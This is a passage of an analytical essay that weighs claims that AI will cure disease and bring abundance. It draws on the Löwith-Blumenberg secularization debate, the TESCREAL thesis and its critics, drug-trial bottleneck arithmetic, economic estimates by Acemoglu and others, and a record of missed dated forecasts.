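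Two German philosophers, Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg, disagreed about whether the modern belief in progress is a Christian hope in secular form. In *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, Löwith argued that Europeans went from trusting in providence to trusting in progress between 1681 and 1756. In 1681 Bossuet published what Löwith calls the last history of the world on Augustine's theological pattern, and in 1756 Voltaire published the first philosophy of history. Voltaire was hostile to religion, but Löwith thought that he and his successors still relied on the Christian idea that history as a whole is heading somewhere.

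Blumenberg replied that Löwith was treating progress as property stolen from the church. In Germany, "secularization" had been a name for the seizure of church property, and Blumenberg thought that anyone who alleges a seizure should identify the property and show that the church owned it. He didn't think Löwith could. Christians had expected God to end history from outside, whereas progress comes from what people do. For most of the Christian era, they had also feared the end more than they hoped for it. Blumenberg traced the idea of progress partly to the seventeenth century, when scientists realized that by sharing a method they could learn more than Aristotle had known and keep learning.

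In Blumenberg's view, modern thinkers did inherit a question from Christianity, which had taught people to ask what history as a whole means. Those who gave up the Christian answer felt obliged to supply another, so they stretched the modest idea that people can keep learning into a promise that history is bound to improve. Blumenberg called this filling of the place left by the old answer "reoccupation", as Torbidoni (2020) explains in *Una reevaluación del debate Löwith-Blumenberg en torno al surgimiento de la modernidad*.

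Blumenberg's distinction helps sort the promises about AI. When Amodei argues that more talent would speed up biology, he is predicting progress of the modest kind, because he is extending a record of research that anyone can examine. When someone promises that a single invention will end disease, poverty and death, the promise takes over the whole role that religious prophecy once filled. The transformation that Kurzweil predicts is harder to place. People would build the first superintelligence, but it might then do things they could neither direct nor understand, which is closer to God stepping in than to scientists sharing a method.

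The dispute continues, and Detlaf defends Löwith in *Karl Löwith’s secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg’s critique*. But even if Löwith was right, a forecast about Alzheimer's drugs could have Christian origins and still come true.

### When the comparison counts as evidence

The comparison is evidence if it shows that people would have held the belief whatever the facts were. A roofer who tells every customer to replace the roof gives them no information. Neither does a movement whose members, in every century, expect salvation within their lifetimes, whatever machines they have. Signs of such a belief include a predicted date that moves each time it arrives and a condition that can explain away any failure.

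The Panacea Society, a religious community in the English town of Bedford, had a condition of that sort. Its founder and her followers campaigned for the bishops of England to gather there and open a sealed box of prophecies, which they believed held the secret of eternal peace. The bishops ignored them. According to Geraci and Robinson, the last member died in 2012 and the box is still unopened, so nobody has been able to check whether it holds that secret.

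Amodei's forecast has conditions too. The 2024 version can't be proved wrong if powerful AI never arrives, and "if we do this right" could be used to explain away almost any disappointment. His unhedged sentence to investors was careless, but it is less like a prophecy than the 2024 version because it is much easier to refute. It will be false if Alzheimer's is still common in 2037.

In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), Geraci weighed the evidence on both sides. No apocalyptic vision had yet come true, which was a reason to doubt the latest ones. But Kurzweil and Moravec could point to measurable improvements in computers, while a prophet who reports a dream has no such evidence. Geraci objected that exponential growth can't last and that a program for answering email is a very long way from a godlike machine. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the growth only has to last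 long enough to produce such a machine. The second still has some force. AI now does far more than answer email, but good results on today's tasks don't show that immortality will follow.

Predictions of doom resemble prophecy just as closely. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) describes a pattern with six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot finds all six in talk about AI, with the researcher who solves alignment as the rescuer. Thelot points to a list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events and concludes that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy" and matter more as a sign of ancient anxieties.

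That doesn't follow, because fears of nuclear war have much the same pattern and governments would be foolish to ignore them. The list is also a biased sample, since nobody would be left to add a prediction of human extinction that had come true. This bias doesn't explain the failed promises of paradise, because people would still be around to record one that was fulfilled.

If resembling prophecy were enough to discredit the promised cures, it would also discredit the warnings of extinction, and then the promises would have no great danger to excuse. Becker can accept this because he calls inevitable utopia and inevitable apocalypse "just stories that we tell", and he mainly objects that the stories distract people from other problems. Critics who fear that AI could kill everyone can't use the comparison so freely.

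## The TESCREAL thesis and its critics

Becker's complaint about technological salvation overlaps with a larger claim by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (*First Monday*, April 2024), they argue that seven connected ideologies drive the race to build advanced AI, and that all seven descend from eugenics, the attempt to breed better human beings. If they are right, the companies are racing because influential people believe in utopia, so that belief helps cause the danger as well as excuse it.

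They coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The letters stand for these movements:

- Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to live much longer, think better and eventually become something more than human.
- Extropians are libertarian transhumanists, first organised in the late 1980s, who want intelligence and lifespans to grow without limit.
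- Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves so quickly that they leave human intelligence far behind.
- Cosmists, in the modern sense, expect people to merge with machines, spread to the stars and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalists belong to a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's blog LessWrong and try to correct the biases in human reasoning.
- Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.
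- Longtermists believe that an action's effects on the distant future are among the most important things about it.

The TESCREAL list mixes predictions, moral views and social circles. A person can be an effective altruist without expecting humans to merge with technology. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has complained about being grouped with cosmists, since he says he has never met one.

Gebru and Torres's argument has four premises:

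1. The seven movements descend from Anglo-American eugenics, by way of transhumanism.
2. Many of the same people belong to them and pay for them.
3. Their members share a vision in which AI brings either paradise or extinction.
4. That vision leads companies to build general systems, which are unsafe because nobody can say exactly what they are for.

They conclude that researchers should build systems with defined tasks, which engineers can test. They accept that many people working on AI hold none of these beliefs, but their claim is about the people who set the goals and provide the money.

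### Descent from eugenics

Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 until 1979. The biologist Julian Huxley links eugenics to transhumanism. He named the transhumanist movement in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* recounts.

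By the 1990s, genetic engineering had raised the possibility of improving people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres call the enthusiasm that followed a second wave of eugenics. Its supporters say they reject the prejudices of the first wave, but according to Jaiswal's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres doubt this. They point to a 1996 mailing list on which leading extropians ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom, then a student, wrote in an email to the list that white people were more intelligent than black people. He apologised in 2023, but Grba objects in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that he never withdrew the claim. Gebru and Torres also quote Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described an internal scoring system that deducted points from a candidate with an average IQ.

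Huxley's two roles are well documented. But effective altruism began with a focus on global poverty, and rationalism with a blog about reasoning, so these movements are linked to Galton more by shared members than by shared doctrine. AI also has separate origins. In 1955, two years before Huxley's essay, the researchers who launched the field wanted to build machines capable of the most advanced human thinking.

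Even if the TESCREAL ideologies did descend from eugenics, that would prove little about whether they are wrong. Galton also helped to invent the statistics of correlation, and epidemiologists use correlation without sharing his views on breeding. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly traces Gebru and Torres's own complaints to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century, but those complaints could still be right.

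It would matter if the old prejudices had survived. The emails and the scoring system show that some people in these circles held ugly views or overrated IQ, but they can't show how common such views are, because Gebru and Torres picked the examples. A survey comparing members with people of similar age and education would be better evidence.

### The same people and the same money

The overlap between the movements is easier to document. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Hassabis sought out Thiel after the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Thiel, Musk and the programmer Jaan Tallinn became early backers of DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million. By Globaia's figures, Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding,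 including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

Some powerful people have openly endorsed the ideas. Musk called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", as Torres noted in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*. Andreessen for a time called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, though he may have adopted the insult as a joke.

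The best-known reply is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), an essay in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan thinks the acronym has some use. An outsider to Silicon Valley may notice assumptions that insiders never mention, just as a medieval peasant visiting America would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan argues that shared assumptions don't make a single ideology. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Yet Yudkowsky concludes that people should stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen concludes that stopping it would kill people.

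Torres has answered this kind of objection by saying that the two camps' visions of the future are "more or less identical", a line quoted in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. The camps do want roughly the same future, but they disagree about whether to pursue it now, and the wrong choice could get everyone killed. A better answer, which draws on Brennan's own concession, is that if the loudest people on both sides assume superintelligence should exist one day, the public may never hear a serious case for doing without it.

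James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object from the left. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they accuse the critics of tying together philosophies that contradict one another and blaming the result on a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. They think the label excuses lazy scholarship by letting people treat a complicated set of ideas as a single thing. They see faults in the bundle too, and want a left-wing futurism that corrects them while keeping the hope that technology can free people. On Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they were still discussing what that futurism would be.

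The label "conspiracy" is unfair to a paper that relies on published books and reported grants, since people can fund their friends without conspiring. But Hughes and Sennesh are right that transhumanism doesn't commit anyone to a particular politics. Extropians wanted markets to decide who gets a longer life, while a socialist could want life extension for everyone at public expense, which would require very different institutions. So we can't infer much about how someone would run an AI company from their transhumanism.

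In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres describes a single movement that dates back to the early 1990s and has been enormously influential in Silicon Valley since about 2015. This is harder to defend than the earlier claim that TESCREAL is a bundle, which can include people who loathe one another's conclusions, because one would expect members of a movement to know that they belong to it.

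Academic critics have made a more modest complaint about who studies these questions. Grba cites Cremer and Luke Kemp, who found in 2021 that scholars of existential risk were mostly white men from rich Western countries, working at well-funded institutions. People with such similar backgrounds may share blind spots and neglect dangers that fall mainly on others. Their estimates of the risk from AI could still be correct, but people unlike them need to check those estimates to find out.

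### Paradise, extinction and thought experiments

Gebru and Torres call utopia and apocalypse two sides of the same coin. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that doom was the "default outcome" of a misaligned system, but he still wanted people to build an aligned one. Gebru and Torres see the hope of utopia as the reason given for building such a system, and the fear of apocalypse as the reason given for trusting the right people to build it.

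Bostrom's definition of existential risk strengthens the connection. As Grba summarises it, the term covers extinction and any failure to reach technological maturity or spread beyond Earth. A peaceful, fair society that stopped inventing things would then belong in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to take some risk with advanced AI, because never building it would also be a catastrophe. But this gives them no reason to hurry, since building it later would still avoid that catastrophe.

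Torres has extended the criticism to the people who most want to stop the race. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Torres argues that the two oppose superintelligence only for now and hide this from their readers. The main evidence is a footnote in a 2024 report, where MIRI said that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and that people should build them once they know how to do so safely.

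The essay also argues that success would end our species just as surely as failure would. Yudkowsky counts technologically altered descendants as part of humanity, so by his definition humanity could survive the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. He has said that he would sacrifice everyone alive if that were the only reliable way to create godlike successors who cared about one another, though he added that this is not the choice people face. Torres calls the idea "digital eugenics", doubts that anyone could keep control of a machine that constantly rewrites itself, and wants a permanent ban.

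The footnote shows that Torres is right about "only for now". The pair's own institute published it, so the view isn't secret, but someone who read only the book could easily miss it. The step from there to extinction is weaker. Yudkowsky mused about clearing everyone off the Earth and leaving it as a park, but in the same conversation he saw a case for letting people choose eternal youth without any changes to their minds. A species whose members choose to change hasn't suffered the same harm as one that is murdered. Still, he leaves it unclear who would choose, and most people would want to know that before agreeing.

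The quarrel matters less here than it seems. Torres agrees with Yudkowsky that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, so both want the companies to stop now. Yudkowsky is also an awkward case for the thesis, because he believes fervently in the utopia but still wants a halt.

Much of Torres's case that these ideas are dangerous rests on philosophers' examples. One is Bostrom's claim that a tiny cut in the risk of extinction can outweigh many present lives. Another is Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person would be better than letting specks of dust into the eyes of more people than there are atoms in the universe. Brennan replies that ethicists invent repugnant cases all the time to find where their principles break down. Philosophers in these circles generally treat bets on minute probabilities as a paradox to escape, and people who worry about AI don't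 think the probability of disaster is minute. They expect advanced AI within decades and fear that it may well go wrong.

Brennan also thinks longtermism is less exotic than it sounds. Most of the people whom climate change will harm haven't been born, and anyone who would pay more for petrol to protect them is already making sacrifices for future people. In Brennan's view, the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Whether someone puts AI ahead of the climate depends on whether they expect it to cause extinction within thirty years.

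This is mostly persuasive, but Brennan concedes that effective altruists and rationalists can't give a principled reason for where they stop following an argument. They refuse to go on once it leads somewhere terrible, which they call "getting off the crazy train". Studies suggest that professional ethicists ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom, but effective altruists and rationalists act on some of theirs, so outsiders have to trust their good sense. That may be fine when someone is deciding how much to give to charity, but it is a poor safeguard when the decision could endanger everyone.

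### Systems with no defined task

The practical conclusion of *The TESCREAL bundle* doesn't depend on its historical claims about Galton. An engineer can test a program that detects crop disease by showing it photographs of healthy and diseased leaves and counting its mistakes. She can't test a machine meant to handle any task this way, because she can't list all the tasks. Gebru and Torres give the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers and solve maths problems. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects such as eating crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days.

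Gebru and Torres add that companies talk about hypothetical dangers to distract from present ones. Globaia repeats their example of Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. The workers were treated badly, but that doesn't show that the future dangers are imaginary.

The argument about testing is a good one, but it is not enough to justify abandoning general systems. A company could test a chatbot separately for each use it permits and for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon. These tests would miss whatever nobody thought to test, and they would miss more as the system became more capable. How much people would lose by relying on narrow systems depends on what narrow systems can do in science and medicine.

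Brennan accuses Torres of wanting to give up far more than chatbots. In 2021 Torres proposed to "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and elsewhere called for an end to economic growth and to attempts to control nature. Brennan points out that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, compared with 96% now, and that premature babies depend on machines to breathe. Torres also condemns Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes, and Brennan asks how Torres would enforce a moratorium on AI without some threat of force.

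Torres should answer that last question, especially after calling for a permanent ban. The rest is a strong reply to what Torres wrote in 2021, although Brennan allows that Torres may have meant something milder. But it barely applies to the 2024 paper, because Gebru didn't write the earlier essays and the paper recommends building useful machines. Torres's account of the problem could also be correct even if the proposed solution would lead to deaths.

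### Ideas, money or rivalry

The thesis's most important claim here, and the hardest to test, is that these beliefs drive AI companies more than money or competition does. Gebru and Torres's best evidence comes from before there was much money to make. The first book on artificial general intelligence, the industry's usual term for advanced AI, appeared in 2007. Ben Goertzel, who later wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, co-edited it, and Shane Legg suggested the term. Contributors described the subject as unpopular. Three years later, Legg founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Greed doesn't explain well why people chose such an unfashionable field, so belief in what advanced AI could do probably helped start the race to build it.

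The evidence that these beliefs keep the AI race going is weaker. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI grew to a reported $10 billion the following year. Investors can want a share of that business whatever they think about posthumans. Bankman-Fried's companies supplied most of Anthropic's early money and collapsed in 2022, yet Anthropic kept growing. The race evidently no longer depends on the movement's donors, though the people in charge may still share the movement's beliefs.

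Leaders' motives are often unclear from their public actions. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and launched xAI within months. He may have believed that only he could build advanced AI safely, or he may have wanted his competitors to wait while he caught up.

Better tests would use cases where the explanations predict different behaviour. Researchers could compare American or Chinese companies whose leaders hold these beliefs with those whose leaders don't. If both groups spend as heavily and take the same risks, the beliefs explain little. Researchers could also study decisions where belief and profit conflict. A true believer should keep working towards superintelligence even if narrow products would earn more, while someone who mainly wants money should switch. Someone driven by rivalry should slow down when rivals credibly agree to do the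 same. Private emails and board minutes would help most, particularly those from before a founder had shares to protect. Musk's praise for longtermism is weak evidence because he gave up nothing by offering it.

Whether belief or money drives the leaders also affects what critics can accuse them of. If they believe in the utopia they promise, rationalization is the wrong charge, because they would be sincerely taking an enormous risk with other people's lives. The charge fits if they are pursuing money and talk about utopia to justify it, but then the ideology isn't causing the danger. DAIR makes both accusations, saying that a worldview rooted in eugenics motivates the race and that its adherents use talk of "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. Both could be true of the same company if its founders started out as believers and its investors now give them reasons not to stop.

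## The argument that the promises are inflated

Critics can compare what the leaders of AI companies promise with how new drugs reach patients and how economies grow, whether belief or money drives the companies. Many who have done so think the promises are too large or the deadlines too short. They argue that a cure requires much more than intelligence, so even a vast supply of intelligence would help less than one might expect.

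### Four years out of eleven

Suppose researchers spend 4 years discovering a new drug and 7 years testing it, so it takes 11 years to reach patients. If AI makes discovery *s* times faster but testing takes just as long, the whole process takes 4/*s* + 7 years. That is 9 years if discovery is twice as fast and 7.4 if it is ten times as fast. Even if discovery took no time, patients would still wait 7 years, because testing is the bottleneck.

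Speed isn't all that matters, because most drugs fail. Only about 8 in every 100 that enter human trials win approval. Imagine an industry that starts from nothing today, and each year takes on enough projects to send 100 drugs into trials. It would win this many approvals:

| Change | Approvals within 10 years | Approvals within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 |
| Instant discovery | 32 | 112 |
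| Success rate doubles to 16% | 0 | 160 |
| Both | 64 | 224 |

Instant discovery brings every drug forward by four years, but the industry still gets only 8 approvals a year after that. Doubling the success rate raises this to 16 a year, so it produces more approvals over twenty years. By itself it adds none in the first ten, because the first drugs are still in testing. Anyone who promises cures within a decade is therefore relying on shorter trials or on drugs already well into development.

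Vas Narasimhan runs the drugmaker Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, so he knows the business and has reason to be hopeful about AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that he told an Anthropic event that drug development could shrink from twelve years to seven or eight. He expected most of the saving to come from faster information handling and operations, with little change in the time that animal tests and human trials take. He also said the success rate could double from 8% to 16%. The Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* reports that he gave the Financial Times a lower figure of 12%. In the example, 12% would mean 120 approvals over twenty years instead of 80, which would help a great many patients but would not eliminate cancer.

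How far the success rate can rise depends on why drugs fail. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and the part of the body it acts on to a lock. AI is getting better at making keys, but most of the drugs that fail in trials already fit their locks. They fail because researchers chose the wrong part of the body to target.

ProMarket overstates AI's progress in designing molecules when it concludes that AI has largely solved that problem but made almost no progress on choosing what the molecules should target. Alex Devereson of the consultancy McKinsey attributes about a quarter of failures in mid- and late-stage trials to drugs having unintended effects elsewhere in the body. Rawat reports in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases* that today's models struggle to predict these effects.

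Even perfect prediction of side effects would raise the success rate of new drugs only a little. Of every 100 drugs, 92 now fail. Suppose side effects caused a quarter of those failures and AI prevented them all. The 23 drugs saved would still have to work, and if they succeeded as often as the other 77, the success rate would rise from 8% to about 10%. Choosing the right biological targets for drugs could raise it far more.

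AlphaFold learned from a large, tidy collection of protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains that no such collection exists for cancer, which is more than 200 different diseases. Measuring a cell's contents kills it, so researchers can't watch the same tumour cells evolve. Laboratory work is also much slower than computing. Novartis researchers working on Huntington's disease used AI to design 15 million compounds and made about 60 of them, according to The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026).

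Amodei expects better drugs to need shorter trials. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, objects that some results can't be hurried. If doctors want to know whether patients stay free of cancer for five years, they have to wait five years. An early sign in the blood that reliably predicted the outcome would shorten the wait, and AI might help find one. But researchers would need evidence that the sign predicts the outcome, and that evidence has to come from trials that run at today's speed.

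The bottleneck argument casts much more doubt on a deadline than on whether a cure will ever come. Seven years of testing would only delay an Alzheimer's drug by seven years. The argument also depends on AI being unable to do much about the slow steps. If AI identified the right drug targets using existing data, the success rate could rise well past 16%. Nobody knows how much can be learned from those data, and this is the main point on which Amodei and the biologists who doubt him disagree.

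### The drugmakers and the Vertex test

In autumn 2026 the Wall Street Journal asked drug company leaders about AI companies' promises. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, recalled a technology leader telling him that AI would cure 90% of human disease within seven years. "That's complete BS," he said, in the part of the report that Mint published.

Leiden said Vertex had about 50 AI companies analyse its data on 10,000 drug compounds, and that none had produced a working drug. "It just doesn't work by itself," he added, according to Johnson's *Drug CEOs Balk at AI Hype on New Drugs*. The Greek business site newmoney reported in *Θα θεραπεύσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον καρκίνο σε 10 χρόνια;* that he still considers AI useful as a scientist's co-pilot.

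The fifty failures are hard to interpret. Leiden described them in an interview, without explaining when the companies did the work, how long they had or what would have counted as success. He also gave no comparison with human chemists. If good chemists had studied the same 10,000 compounds and found nothing either, the problem might be the compounds. Most promising drugs fail whoever designs them, so a short test would probably produce no working drug even if the tools were useful.

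The test is good evidence against a company's claim that its software can already invent drugs unaided, but weak evidence about the system Amodei has in mind, which would direct experiments as well as analyse old results. If his deadline is 2036, though, such a system has to arrive soon, because drugs take years to test.

Other executives were more polite. Pascal Soriot, the head of AstraZeneca, called the idea that AI will cure cancer "maybe a little bit of a jump". George Yancopoulos, the chief scientist at Regeneron, did not expect AI to cut fifteen years of work to five. Sebastian Guth of Bayer said a team there had used AI to search 100 million patient records in a few days for the five diseases best suited to the company's gene-editing technology. He didn't think that amounted to AI curing a disease by itself.

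These executives have their own interests, since they sell expertise that AI companies say machines will soon match, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both bought biotech firms. But drugmakers would also make a lot of money from AI that worked, and they are spending on it. AstraZeneca recently agreed to pay Insitro $40 million upfront to look for new treatments. Drugmakers are acting as if they expect AI to be useful but not to end disease by 2036.

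Some obstacles are economic rather than biological. Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, notes that new antibiotics are unprofitable because doctors must use them sparingly to avoid resistance. Marcus quotes her to argue that Silicon Valley keeps misunderstanding what holds medicine back. Anthropic has partly answered this by starting its own research on diseases that drug companies neglect, but that work covers only the early stages, and someone will still have to pay for the trials.

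### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument about the whole economy. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades. Inventors first develop a new method, such as the language model, then companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations decide whether to use them. Each step has its own speed limit, so rapid progress in the laboratory needn't bring equally rapid change outside it.

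Software is a good test of this because AI is furthest along there. Narayanan divides a software engineer's job into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and checking, delivering and maintaining it. If writing the code took no time at all, the job would still take two-thirds as long. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), he says that AI now writes most code, yet employment of software engineers is still growing. He finds that deciding and delivering have, if anything, expanded to fill the time saved.

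Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their position and softened it on one important point. In September 2025 they published a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, in which they regretted that readers took "normal" to mean mundane. They also admitted that they should have been more explicit about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. At that time they thought their argument would hold even if this happened, because the limits on AI's effects lie mostly outside the technology.

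By July 2026 Narayanan was less categorical. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still thought that no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. But the framework might not hold after a discontinuity, so it can't rule out Amodei's forecast, which is about a system far more capable than today's.

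Some evidence suggests that AI is speeding up its own development. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, notes that Anthropic had blacked out much of the data in METR's report and that spending on computing was growing even faster. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that AI's effect on its own progress would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The discontinuity may come, but a doubling isn't enough to show that it has begun.

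*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects more simply that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show they will keep resembling those of past technologies. The objection is fair, but it applies to optimists too, because if history is a poor guide to AI, no one can use it to show that the cures will come on time.

### How much abundance

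Economists have tried to put a number on the promise of abundance. Daron Acemoglu, who later shared a Nobel Prize in economics, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will take on by the average saving on each task:

- AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and using it would be profitable for about 23% of those within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks.
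- In experiments, AI cut the labour cost of a task by about 27%. Labour is only about half the cost of production, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
- Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade.

He then lowered this to 0.53%, because the experiments had used fairly easy tasks. On his figures, the economy would end the decade about 1% larger than it would have been without AI.

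Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could make the world economy 7% larger over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published figures into Acemoglu's formula and got a middle estimate of 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or about 7% over a decade. The large gap therefore comes mainly from disagreement about how many tasks AI will take on and how much it will save.

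Acemoglu took his cost savings from experiments with early AI tools, so 0.53% is a reasonable guess for those tools but a poor forecast for much better ones. If AI could profitably take on half of all tasks and halve their cost, multiplying the two figures as he does would give 25%. He also left out major scientific discoveries, so his estimate can't be used against the promise of cures.

Even if AI were very capable, the tasks it couldn't do would limit how far prices fell. If it did half the tasks in the economy for free, people would still have to pay for the other half, and goods would cost about half as much as before. For most goods to become nearly free, as Altman has suggested, machines would have to do almost everything, including physical work such as building houses and mending pipes.

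Higher output at one stage may also not reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. This gap fits Narayanan's account of the job, though it could also be temporary if companies need a few years to learn how to test and sell so much code. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

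### Who would get the gains

A richer economy could still leave many people poorer. Acemoglu expected AI to widen the gap between income from owning capital and income from work. If an employer replaces a worker who earns £30,000 with software that costs £5,000, the employer keeps the £25,000 saved unless competition brings prices down or the government taxes it.

Altman recognised this in *Moore's Law for Everything*, which proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year and sharing the money among all American adults. He thought each might receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. His version of abundance for everyone therefore depends on Congress as well as on technology, and Musk's "universal high income" also needs someone to pay it.

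Medicine has the same problem. Vertex, the company that ran the test with 50 AI firms, sells Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment that frees most patients with sickle cell disease from severe attacks of pain. Its list price in the United States is $2.2 million, and most people with the disease live in Africa. So a disease can be curable and still common. Amodei's claim that cancer will be a relic of the past is much stronger than a claim that doctors will know how to cure it, because the treatment would have to reach nearly everyone who needs it.

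### The record of dated promises

Doctors and politicians promised to end major diseases long before AI companies did. The oncologist Vinay Prasad recalls Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, promising that by 2015 doctors would use genomics to choose a patient's blood pressure pill. The deadlines for several other promises have also passed.

| Promise | Date | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
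| American campaigners and members of Congress: conquer cancer | About 1970 | 1976 | Missed. The US cancer death rate rose until 1991, then fell by about a third |
| Andrew von Eschenbach, head of the US National Cancer Institute: end suffering and death from cancer | 2003 | 2015 | Missed. Nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015 |
| Collins: choose blood pressure pills by genomics | Before 2015 | 2015 | Missed. Doctors still choose most of them without a genetic test |
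| IBM: Watson for Oncology will help doctors choose cancer treatments | 2013 | None | IBM's own documents described some of its advice as unsafe and incorrect |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer: AI will outperform radiologists, so stop training them | 2016 | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | He withdrew the claim. The Mayo Clinic employs 55% more radiologists |
| Musk: more than a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Missed |
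| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed across the industry, but AI wrote most code by 2026 |
| Hassabis: first human trials at Isomorphic Labs, his drug company | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Not begun with weeks left |
| Hassabis: perhaps cure all diseases | April 2025 | About 2035 | Open |
| Amodei: cure most human disease | 2026 | 2031–2036 | Open |

A list like this can't show how often such promises fail, because people remember the spectacular failures. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* has the same weakness, since it selected 29 predictions that had all failed. It does note that the recent forecasters were usually right about the direction of progress and wrong about its speed or scope. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu recalls examining futurists' predictions in 2022, including Kurzweil's, and finding both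 the predictions and the reasoning generally wrong.

The war on cancer missed its deadline by decades but contributed to real progress. Watson for Oncology achieved much less. STAT reported in 2018 that IBM had trained it largely on a small number of invented patients, another example of the shortage of good data. Hinton was partly right, since hospitals now use AI widely in radiology. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 models, mostly in its radiology department. But he wrongly assumed that a machine that reads scans well would leave radiologists with nothing to do.

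Altman has avoided this kind of test by not giving a date. In September 2025 he wrote that "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer". AI data centres worldwide now use about 30 gigawatts, by Transformer's estimate, and cancer has not been cured. This doesn't refute his claim, because he said "maybe" and those data centres mostly do other work, but a claim that nothing could refute shouldn't persuade anyone.

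Amodei has criticised this kind of talk himself. In the August 2026 post where he called the promise to cure cancer a cliché, he wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He took responsibility for that, and added that what will work is actually curing cancer. But he didn't withdraw the forecast, and three months later he repeated it to investors.

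### The sceptics' record

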